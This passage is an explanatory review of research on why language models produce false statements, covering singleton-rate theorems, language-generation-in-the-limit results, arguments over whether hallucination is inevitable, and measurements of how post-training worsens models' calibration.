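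The singleton rate is a share of examples, not of people. If a text gives Albert Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's birthdays once each, the rate is two out of ten, or 20%, although two of the three people are singletons.

In the theory, singletons (facts that appear only once in the training text) only measure how much the text has left out. The ideal model that Kalai and colleagues construct remembers every fact it has seen, including singletons, and makes errors only about facts it has never seen.

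The singleton theorem applies to questions that each have one correct answer, drawn at random from a set of options and independent of the answers to other questions. "I don't know" also counts as valid. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. For birthdays, this size is 364, so the second term is about 0.55%. The third term accounts for random variation in a sample of N examples.

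The bound holds for every learning algorithm. As Kalai and colleagues make explicit in their proof, the true answers to unseen questions had no effect on training, so we can treat them as if they were drawn at random after training finished. No method can guess such answers better than chance.

Kalai and colleagues use an imagined singleton rate of 20% for birthdays and say that a base model should then hallucinate on at least 20% of them. That is a good approximation for very large texts, but the guaranteed floor depends on the number of examples. With δ at zero, it works out as follows:

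| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Guaranteed error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 32.9% | None |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% |
| 1 billion | 0.5% | 18.9% |

Below about 330,000 examples, the theorem guarantees nothing at this singleton rate, so it leaves open whether the model would make fewer errors.

The second half of the theorem shows that there is a calibrated model whose error rate, again with 99% probability, is at most 364/365 of the singleton rate plus 13/√N. For a billion examples, that is about 20.0%, so the lower bound could hardly be any higher.

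### A false birthday as an improbable answer

The model behind that ceiling gives the true date for any person it has seen. For anyone else, it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, if "I don't know" never appears in the source. Nearly all of its answers about these people are false, but no single false date is likely, so its errors don't follow a single most probable route.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text helps less than one would expect, and the theorem already allows for it. A calibrated model declines to answer as often as the source does, whether or not the model has seen the answer. For example, the person who wrote an obituary knew the date of birth and had no need to write "I don't know", even if the model never read that obituary.

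Suppose the source answers birthday questions 90% of the time and says "I don't know" the other 10%. For an unknown person, the ideal model gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%. Sampling therefore produces a false date almost 90% of the time. Greedy decoding would always give "I don't know", because that is the most probable answer. For people the model has seen, greedy decoding would give the true date, which has a probability of 90%. It would therefore produce no false birthdays in this idealised case.

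Real models don't match this example as neatly, partly because people rarely write down a question about a stranger's birthday and then admit they don't know the answer. But the example shows that the theory and the single-route claim are separate explanations, because under the theory a base model can produce many falsehoods that are far less probable than its top answers.

### Testing the theory on films and biographies

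Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. "Monofact" is Kalai and Vempala's earlier term for a fact that appears there once.

The first experiment used bigram models, very simple language models that choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and consisted of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and then generated 10,000 of its own. A generated statement was false if it didn't match any real entry, for example because it named the wrong director. To vary the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns drew the number of copies of each fact from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts appeared very often and most appeared rarely.

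As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theory predicts this increase, and a slope of one half is compatible with it because the theory's bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts, though, because with the number of statements fixed at 10,000, a higher singleton rate also means more distinct facts. A bigram model that has reached the genre "drama" has no record of which film it was describing, so it may produce the year of any drama. More films create more possible mix-ups, even if the model's training text covers all of them. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer memory made fewer false statements but showed the same overall relationship, which suggests that these mix-ups aren't the whole explanation.

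They then gave some training statements extra weight to change calibration without changing the singleton rate. Adding one extra count for 312 of 5,000 statements, about 6%, halved the share of false statements in some cases. When they did the same for all 5,000, the effect disappeared, because doubling every count leaves the probabilities unchanged. The result is consistent with the theorem, because the minimum rate of false statements is lower for a more miscalibrated model. The extra weight moved probability towards statements the model had already learned and away from the rest, which were uncertain.

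The second set of experiments used four transformers, two sizes each of GPT-2 and Google's T5. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned them on invented biographies that gave a person's name, date of birth, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates led to fewer false statements and faster learning.

The paper's headline reduction in hallucination, up to 40%, comes from the smallest model, T5-small. At a singleton rate of 27.65%, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the biographies ten times during the last third of training. The hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but the hallucination rate stayed higher.

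In GPT-2, by contrast, repeating examples late in training increased the hallucination rate, and repeating them at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. GPT-2 is a decoder-only model, like most current chatbots, so the 8–10% reduction is probably a better guide to how much this method could help them. The models in both families are also old and small, and had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text before the experiment.

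### How well real facts fit the assumptions

Real training text contains errors, which would normally add to the false statements the theorems predict. Other assumptions in Kalai and Vempala's original version matter more for what the theory can explain: that each document contains at most one fact, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

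The last assumption is the strongest. If someone has the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and correctly predict a lunch that nobody recorded. Kalai and Vempala allow for some unevenness but accept that a model might make fewer errors about such predictable people. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that the original assumptions leave a model almost no chance of saying something both new and true.

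Truth also has a narrow meaning in this version. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce, and everything else as a hallucination. If the source were Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain would count as false.

The theory estimates how many false statements a base model will make about arbitrary facts, but it makes the simplifying assumption that all wrong answers are equally likely. It therefore can't explain why some invented package names appeared in all ten runs.

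### Invented citations and other errors of poor models

Invented citations are among the best-known hallucinations, but the singleton theorem doesn't predict them. A real paper usually appears in many places, such as a journal's website, its authors' own pages and the reference lists of other papers. The singleton rate for papers and books should therefore be low, and so should the theorem's lower bound on the error rate. The actual error rate could still be high, but the errors would need another explanation.

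Kalai and colleagues suggest that the errors may come from the model itself, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Kalai and Vempala made a similar suggestion in 2024. A model may have more parameters than there are articles, but it also needs them for everything else it has learned. They point out that this is a reason to let a model consult a database while it writes, even if the database contains only the training text.

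The same reduction to "is it valid?" covers such cases. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach, whatever its parameters and threshold. If opt is high, every model of that type must have a high error rate, apart from the usual corrections. When each question has exactly one correct answer out of C options, the bound becomes

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt,

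and the correction for calibration disappears.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two and were common in the 1980s and 1990s. Two sentences begin "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". They should end with "her mind" and "his mind", but the model predicts the next word from "out of" alone, so its prediction is the same for both. The best possible misclassification rate is therefore one half, and with two options the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × ½ × ½, or 50%. More training text wouldn't help, because the word that decides the answer, "She" or "He", isn't one of the two words the model uses.

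Letter counting may be a modern case of errors caused by a poor model. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, though the correct answer is one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and counts correctly. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, a missing fact wouldn't explain V3's error, and Kalai and colleagues take this as evidence that V3 was a poor model for the task.

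"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also lists causes that don't depend on whether a fact appears only once in the training text. Some questions have answers that are too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says when the model doesn't have the key. Other questions differ from anything in the training text. A model that has seen many questions about which of two things is heavier may answer wrongly when asked to compare a pound of feathers with a pound of lead.

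Limited memory can lead a model to produce false statements even if it was trained on every fact. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study a model that assigns each statement a level of confidence that it belongs to a known list of facts. The facts are random, so the model can't compress them by finding a pattern, and it doesn't have enough memory to store them all exactly. Guo and Li prove that, when true statements are rare among plausible ones, the most efficient use of memory is to assign high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to some false statements, rather than to forget some facts or lower confidence in all of them.

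Their result is that a system that accepts every real fact and wrongly accepts a share ε of the false statements needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. With ten bits per fact, it can get ε down to 1/1,024. If there are a million plausible false references for every real one, the system would accept nearly 1,000 false references for each real one. With 20 bits per reference, it would still accept about one.

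Here the model gives a particular false statement the same high confidence as a fact, rather than spreading its confidence evenly over 365 birthdays. Its stored memory would keep that confidence the same each time someone asked. Such an error would be confident and stable, as the single-route claim describes, but it would have no source in the training text. The way the system happens to compress true statements determines which false ones it accepts.

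Guo and Li found this tendency in small transformers they trained on random strings, and in larger pretrained models they fine-tuned on made-up identification numbers and on the ISBNs of real books. But their theory is about how confidently a model accepts a statement it is given, and a model might confidently accept a false reference that it would rarely write itself.

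## Must a model that says new things sometimes say false ones?

A model that only repeated true sentences from its training text would never state a falsehood, but it could add nothing to that text. Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives a minimum error rate for calibrated models. Other theorists have asked whether any program, calibrated or not, can go beyond its examples without making mistakes. Their answers differ mainly because they define a mistake differently and expect the program to produce a wider or narrower range of correct statements.

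### A game of producing new valid strings

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) describes a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The game starts with a list of candidate languages, where a "language" can be any infinite set of strings, such as all true statements of some kind. The list may be infinite but must be countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

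The adversary secretly picks one language and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the algorithm must produce a string from the same language that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. Nobody tells the algorithm whether it was right. It succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it produces is valid.

Suppose the candidates are sequences of whole numbers with a fixed step, and the adversary reveals 5 and 11. The step could be 1, 2, 3 or 6, and the sequence could start at 5, start earlier, or extend downwards forever. All these sequences contain 17, 23 and 29, so the algorithm can safely produce those numbers without knowing which sequence the adversary picked. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for most lists of candidate languages, no algorithm can reliably identify the right one from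 valid examples alone.

Other lists have no such safe strings. An algorithm could then choose the first language on the list that fits the examples and keep it until a new example contradicts it. This fails if an earlier language contains every string in the true one plus some extras. Valid examples will never contradict that language, so the algorithm may keep producing the extra strings forever.

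Kleinberg and Mullainathan's solution uses what they call critical languages. A language is critical if it contains all the examples so far and is a subset of every earlier language on the list that also contains them. Each critical language is therefore a subset of the critical ones before it. The true language eventually becomes critical and stays so. Any earlier language that doesn't contain all of it lacks some true string, and is ruled out when the adversary reveals that string, as it eventually must.

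At step t, the algorithm considers the first t languages and produces a new string from the last critical one. Once the true language is among them and critical, the last critical language is the true one or a subset of it, so every new string is valid.

This works for every countable list and needs no assumptions about probability. A program can therefore keep producing new statements and eventually stop producing false ones, but it cannot determine when it has made its last mistake. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved only for finite lists that a fixed number of examples, known in advance, is enough.

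### The trade-off between hallucination and breadth

Early on, the algorithm produces too much, including false strings. It later avoids them by restricting its output to smaller and smaller parts of the true language, so it may end up producing very little of what is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this narrowing to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small range of outputs. They left open whether any algorithm could avoid the narrowing.

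Suppose language A contains every string made only of the letter "a", and language B contains only those of even length. The adversary has revealed "aa", "aaaa" and "aaaaaa", which belong to both. A string of eight "a"s is valid in either language, but "aaa" is valid only in A. If the algorithm can produce "aaa", it hallucinates when B is the true language. If it rules out odd lengths, it misses half of the strings when A is the true language.

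With two candidates, the difficulty is temporary. The algorithm can assume B until it sees a string of odd length, which must eventually appear if A is the true language. With infinitely many candidates, the difficulty may never end. Suppose the candidates are "all whole numbers from −1 upwards", "all whole numbers from −2 upwards" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". At any point, the examples seen so far have a smallest number, say −7. If the algorithm always assumes the language starts at the smallest number seen, it will always leave out infinitely many numbers when the true language is "all whole numbers". If it treats every negative number as allowed, it will make errors when the true language has a smallest number.

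Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas proved that this conflict is general in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). They call a generator consistent if the probability that it can produce anything except new valid strings falls to zero as it sees more examples. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every new valid string rises to one. For any list on which identifying the true language is impossible, no generator that writes one token at a time can have both properties.

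Their proof shows that a generator with both properties could be used to identify the language. The strings it could produce, together with the examples, would eventually be exactly the true language. Someone could then check any string against the generator to work out which language on the list was the true one, which Gold and Angluin had shown to be impossible. A generator that eventually settles on a fixed set of possible outputs can't avoid all errors even under a weaker form of breadth that lets it leave out any finite number of valid strings.

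Kalavasis and colleagues show that negative examples help. If the adversary also reveals strings labelled as invalid, consistency and breadth are both possible for every countable list. In the example with whole numbers, the label "−8 is invalid" would show at once that the language has a start, at −7. Kalavasis and colleagues see this result as a theoretical reason to use human feedback in post-training, since ordinary training text contains few sentences labelled as false.

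The definition of consistency is so strict that a model fails it even if it would produce a false string only once in a trillion attempts. Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out that language models commonly give every string some probability, so no theorem is needed to show that they hallucinate in this sense. How often a chatbot makes errors matters far more to its users than whether it could ever make one.

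### New statements and the probability that they are false

Das and Srivastava measure how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text, and call this its innovation rate. They use Kalai and Vempala's framework, in which the training text contains no errors. U is the set of statements missing from that text, and K is the largest number of statements that could be true. The innovation rate is then g(U), and g(H) is the probability that the model produces a false statement.

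A model that hallucinates must innovate, because every false statement is missing from a text that contains only true ones. Das and Srivastava proved that the reverse is nearly always true as well. If g(U) is above zero, then

Pr[g(H) > 0] ≥ 1 − K/|U|,

where the probability covers the different ways the world could be, given the training text.

The proof keeps Kalai and Vempala's assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. At most K of them are true, so each is true with probability at most K/|U|. Any particular new statement the model might produce is therefore false with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, and one false statement is enough to show that the model sometimes says false things.

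In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 birthdays are in the training text, which leaves 36,420 unseen statements. These aren't equally likely to be true. A different date for someone whose birthday is in the text is certainly false, while each date for one of the other 20 people has a 1-in-365 chance of being true. Das and Srivastava also prove a version for such cases, in which an unseen statement may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one. Here r is about 5, and the bound becomes 1 − rK/|U|, or 98.6%. If a model could produce just one new date for one of those 20 people, the exact probability that the date is false would be 99.7%.

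Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies fully only to calibrated models. Under Das and Srivastava's assumptions, though, bad calibration reliably helps a model avoid hallucination only if it stops the model from saying anything new, as with the model that repeats its 80 known birthdays.

They also give a bound on the rate. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, for any δ between K/|U| and 1,

g(H) ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

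If there are a million unseen statements for every true one and δ is 1%, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false. This figure is wrong for real chatbots because the assumption of equal likelihood leaves out everything a model can infer.

A further bound is that, with probability at least 1 − K/|U|, the false share of the model's new statements is at least 1/(K + 1). The proof considers two cases. If the model spreads its probability thinly over many unseen statements, at most K of them are true, so the rest of the probability falls on false ones. If it puts a lot of probability on one unseen statement, that statement is almost certainly false. The single-route claim describes only the second case, but the theorem predicts false statements in both.

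Das and Srivastava tested the link on simple models that predicted each word from the one to six words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 customer reviews. A human judge and four language models counted an output as a hallucination if it couldn't be a review. The share of hallucinations closely followed the innovation rate. But the experiment is weak evidence about false facts, because text that couldn't be a review is mostly garbled, while a hallucination in the usual sense is plausible.

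### When the errors never stop

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may make only finitely many mistakes, but real models go on making them. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, changed the game to allow errors forever and limited their share instead. If |W_t| is the number of wrong outputs in the first t steps, an algorithm "β-generates" when

lim sup |W_t|/t ≤ β as t → ∞,

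which means that the share of errors eventually stays below any level above β.

For some collections of languages, provably no algorithm can succeed with only finitely many errors, but one can succeed if its errors need only shrink to a zero share of its output. The proof's example is an endless tree in which every node has two branches below it. The top node holds one string, each node in the next layer holds two, each node in the layer after that holds three, and so on. Each language consists of all the strings along one endless path down from the top.

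When the adversary reveals a string from a node, the node's other strings must also be valid, so the algorithm can safely produce one of them. The algorithm risks an error only when the adversary reveals the last string at a node, because it must then guess which branch comes next, and the adversary can take the other one. These errors continue forever but become rarer. Finishing 100 nodes takes at least 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 examples, so by then at most 2% of the outputs are wrong. After 1,000 nodes, at most 0.2% are.

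Panigrahi and colleagues also found that, for every β above 0 and up to 1, there is a collection for which the lowest achievable error share is β. For the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers, that share is 1. The adversary can always reveal a number larger than any the algorithm has produced so far, so the algorithm is never right.

All these collections are uncountable, meaning that no numbered list could include every language in them. For countable collections, an algorithm never needs to make more than finitely many errors. Panigrahi and colleagues report Kleinberg and Wei's result that an algorithm can also cover at least half of the true language in a countable collection, measured by long-run density. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because the adversary may reveal the other half before the algorithm can produce it. Fairly wide coverage therefore remains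 possible, although Kalavasis and colleagues ruled out complete coverage without hallucination.

Collections of birthdays are among the hardest. If there are infinitely many people and each could have any of 365 birthdays, the possible combinations are uncountable. Whenever the algorithm gives a date for someone new, the adversary can reveal a different date for that person, so the algorithm is wrong every time. But if each birthday could be worded in many ways, the algorithm could restate the ones it had seen, just as it uses up the remaining strings at a node of the tree. The algorithm can therefore safely produce new sentences that reword or follow from what it already has, but it risks error when it adds new information it cannot infer.

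Allowing more errors doesn't always increase breadth, either. Panigrahi and colleagues constructed a collection of languages in which an algorithm can eventually avoid all errors but can guarantee only a vanishing share of the true language. Even an algorithm allowed any number of errors can guarantee no more. They leave open whether extra errors would increase breadth in other collections.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

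Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no training method could eliminate hallucination. They assume that each question has exactly one correct output, and they say that a model hallucinates if it gives any other output to even one question. Their proof numbers all the models in a set, at every stage of training, and all the questions. It then defines the correct answer to each question as something different from the answer of the model with the same number:

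| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 0 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 1 | No | **No** | Yes |
| Model 2 | Yes | Yes | **Yes** |
| Correct answer | No | Yes | No |

Every model gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to each question must also differ from the answers of all lower-numbered models, every model gets infinitely many questions wrong.

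The weakness is that the proof sets the correct answers after the models' outputs are known. It shows that for every model there is some possible set of correct answers that the model would get wrong, but not that those are the correct answers in our world. Kalavasis and colleagues make a similar objection. They compare the task to predicting the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s when either could come next, which no program can be sure of getting right.

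Xu and colleagues also identify problems that would take current models too long to compute, such as listing all 2ⁿ strings of length n over two letters. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain errors on problems a model can compute. A false birthday is one of these errors, because looking up a stored date takes very little computation.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the proof in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but deny that it matters in practice, because infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose half of users' questions are one character long, a quarter are two characters long, and the share keeps halving with each extra character. The infinitely many possible questions longer than 20 characters would then make up only about one in a million of the questions asked. Suzuki and colleagues proved that,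 with enough correct training examples, the probability of hallucination can fall below any chosen level.

However, Suzuki and colleagues' proof relies on a program that memorises answers and returns an empty string for any other question. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, so no real training text could cover them all. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of data can be huge, and they don't propose the program for practical use. Their result undermines the argument from computability but doesn't show that a practical model could avoid hallucination.

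Kalai and colleagues give a simpler reason why hallucination isn't inevitable. A model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu and colleagues agree that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they reply that once a model answers a question outside its training data, it is wrong under some possible set of correct answers. Even so, Kalai and colleagues' question-answering system, with its database and calculator, would still be right every time in the actual world.

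But abstaining narrows the range of questions a model answers. To be useful without hallucinating, a model has to abstain on the questions it would get wrong and answer most of the others.

The theorems treat errors, abstention and outside information differently:

| Work | What counts as an error | Abstention | Looking things up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues | Any output except the one correct one, on even one question | Allowed, but the result applies once the model answers an unseen question | The main theorem doesn't apply |
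| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any possible output that is invalid, however improbable | Avoids errors but gives up breadth | Other programs count as part of the generator |
| Das and Srivastava | A statement that the source of the training text can't produce | Safe if the training text contains "I don't know" | The documents count as extra training text |
| Panigrahi and colleagues | Each step without a new valid string | Not an option | Not part of the game |
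| Kalai and colleagues | A plausible falsehood, weighted by its probability | Counts as valid | The analysis still applies |

The entries on looking things up are compatible because they concern different limits. Xu and colleagues exempt models with outside knowledge because such models learn about the correct answers from a source other than training examples. Das and Srivastava treat the model and its documents as one system, which can still hallucinate if it goes beyond both the training text and the documents. For example, a model can copy a stranger's birthday from a database and say something true that was missing from its training text. But searching doesn't help if no document gives the date, and the model then has to guess or abstain.

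## Does a model's confidence track the truth?

A model can abstain on the questions it would get wrong only if something distinguishes them from the questions it would get right. The natural candidate is the probability of its answer. In a well-calibrated model, answers with a probability of 90% are true about 90% of the time, so false answers rarely have a high probability. If the single-route claim is right and false answers usually do have a high probability, any model that makes many errors is badly calibrated. For example, if 40% of a model's answers are false and nearly all of its answers have a probability above 90%, its probabilities are too high by about 30 points or more on average.

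### Measuring calibration

Researchers usually summarise calibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort N answers into groups with similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that are true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m, accₘ is the share of them that are true, and confₘ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers that fall into two groups:

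| Group | Answers | Average confidence | True answers | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High confidence | 6 | 90% | 3 (50%) | 40 points |
| Low confidence | 4 | 40% | 2 (50%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but the formula uses the absolute value of each gap, so the two don't cancel out.

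A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish true answers from false ones. Five of the ten answers are true, so a model that gave all ten a confidence of 50% would have an ECE of zero. AUROC measures how well confidence separates true answers from false ones, as the chance that a true answer ranks above a false one. But it doesn't measure whether the confidence matches the share of answers that are true. If every true answer has a confidence of 99% and every false one 98%, the AUROC is a perfect 1, however many answers are false.

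Lucky guesses put a ceiling on AUROC in multiple-choice tests. Althoubi assumes that a model knows the answers to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c. A lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one, so the AUROC can't exceed

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a.

Google's Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right. Under these assumptions, it got 18.1% of the questions right without guessing, 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the ceiling was 0.735. Agreement among its repeated answers scored 0.605, which is poor compared with 1 but less so compared with that ceiling.

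### Four quantities called confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Sydney". Its confidence could mean any of the following:

- the probability of the tokens in that answer;
- the probability of its meaning, which adds up "Sydney", "It's Sydney" and every other wording;
- a percentage that the model states when someone asks how sure it is;
- a signal that a separate program reads from the model's internal values.

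When an answer has many names, as Saint Basil's Cathedral does, its meaning can be probable even if no single wording is very probable.

A model generates a stated percentage the same way it generates other text, so the percentage's accuracy depends on what training taught the model to write about itself. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) finds that stated confidence isn't always stable, and describes it as "a reporting interface rather than the model's underlying uncertainty". It proposes training the probabilities of meanings instead. The model answers a question several times, and the training rewards each correct answer for agreeing with the other answers and each incorrect answer for disagreeing with them. If this works, false answers will vary more, and semantic entropy will detect more of them.

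A model's confidence can also depend on who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) attributes part of the miscalibration of post-trained models to the way they assess their own answers. According to the summary in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such a model is more confident in an answer presented as its own output than in the same answer from the user. Whether the answer is true doesn't depend on who wrote it, so at least one of the two confidence levels must be inaccurate.

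### Early results

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave the first broad evidence that language models could be well calibrated. They tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights on multiple-choice questions, and used the probability a model assigned to an option's letter as its confidence in that option. The largest models were well calibrated, even on TruthfulQA, and calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

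This result depended on the question format. Listing the options avoids the problem that one answer can be worded in many ways. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely. This suggests that models may also abstain too rarely, since abstaining also requires rejecting every specific answer.

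For questions without answer options, researchers had the model answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". This probability was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated without worked examples in the prompt, but well calibrated with 20. It separated true answers from false ones better when the prompt also showed other answers the model had given.

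They also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer correctly, using labels from 30 sampled answers to each trivia question. The models predicted this well on new trivia questions (AUROC 0.86), but little of this ability carried over to a story-completion test (0.61). Adding story-completion examples to the training raised the AUROC on that test to 0.85.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. The base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the match was much worse after post-training.

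Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar effect in models trained on human preferences, and largely corrected it by computing the probabilities at a temperature of 2.5. For two options, this changes probabilities of 99% and 1% to about 86% and 14%. The same temperature worked on three different tests, so post-training seems to have exaggerated the models' preferences without scrambling them. They warned that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature could not correct.

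### Base models and the probability of a meaning

Multiple-choice results are weak evidence about open questions, where the model has to produce the false answer itself. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each open question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated, the most common answer is right on, for example, 70% of the questions where it makes up 70% of the samples.

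The experiments, more than 650 in all, covered trivia and mathematics, and models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence. Size made no clear difference to calibration. Small models gave more wrong answers, but their answers were also more spread out.

This calibration is strong evidence against the single-route claim for base models. Suppose a calibrated model answers 50 questions with 90% confidence and another 50 with 30% confidence. It gets about 5 of the first 50 wrong and 35 of the others, so only about 5 of its 40 errors are answers it would give nearly every time. A calibrated model can make many highly probable errors only if it gives far more highly probable correct answers.

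When base models reasoned before answering, their confidence no longer matched their accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, and wrong answers were a minority of the samples. But the most common answer's share was well below 100%, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted such a failure, because a model can't easily tell before it starts reasoning which answer it will reach.

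### How post-training makes errors more confident

Rewards for correct answers can raise accuracy and damage calibration at the same time. If a model's preferred answer to a set of questions is right 60% of the time and its second choice 40% of the time, next-word prediction favours giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Sampling from those probabilities gives an accuracy of 52%. A reward for correct answers favours giving the preferred answer every time, which raises accuracy to 60%, just as greedy decoding would. But confidence rises to 100%, so the calibration error goes from zero to 40 points.

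Several experiments fit this account. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base model and a version trained further on example responses were better calibrated than a third version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) used identical data for each method on a small Qwen model and found the same ordering. Reinforcement learning also led to worse calibration than training on examples. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than training on examples did, but left the models overconfident.

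One more round of training can worsen a model's calibration only modestly. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised one measure of Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. The model had already been through post-training, which may have caused much of its calibration error.

The most detailed evidence on false answers comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They put 22,267 trivia questions to five base models and their post-trained versions, using greedy decoding, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The table also gives these errors as a share of all answers at that level:

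| Model | Wrong answers at 95% or more, base | The same, post-trained | Share of such answers that were wrong, base | The same, post-trained | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
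| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of confident errors grew by a factor of 10 to 35 after post-training. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a fairer comparison, because post-training also produced many more confident correct answers. In a calibrated model, no more than 5% of answers at this confidence level should be wrong. All the base models met that standard, but none of the post-trained models did.

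Most wrong answers still had a confidence far below 100%. Across the five post-trained models, about 10% of wrong answers reached 95% confidence, compared with 0.7% for the base models. Huang and colleagues resampled the answers to the questions behind these confident errors ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and in 68.4% of cases the same false answer came back every time. About 7% of the post-trained models' wrong answers were therefore both confident and fully repeatable. Less confident errors may repeat just as reliably, but the researchers didn't resample them.

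The measure of confidence also needs care. Huang and colleagues took a kind of average over the n tokens in the answer,

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n),

which is higher than the probability of the answer as a whole. If a reply of 20 tokens has one doubtful token with a probability of 40% and 19 that are certain, it scores 95.5%. The doubtful token may be the only one that carries the fact.

The repeat test shows that something like this happened. It used nucleus sampling with a 90% threshold, so any token with a probability above 90% was always chosen. The 31.6% of confident errors that varied between repeats must therefore each have contained at least one token below 90%. Longer replies could also make a post-trained model look more confident without any change in its certainty about the fact.

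Huang and colleagues tested whether the chat format caused the increase in confident errors by giving three post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models. Confident errors fell but were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. They conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase, but their counts don't support that for every model. The base version of Mistral 7B made 63 confident errors, while the post-trained version made 1,630 with the chat format and 864 without it, so about half of the increase remained without the chat format. About a third remained for Qwen3-8B and about 15% for Llama 3 8B.

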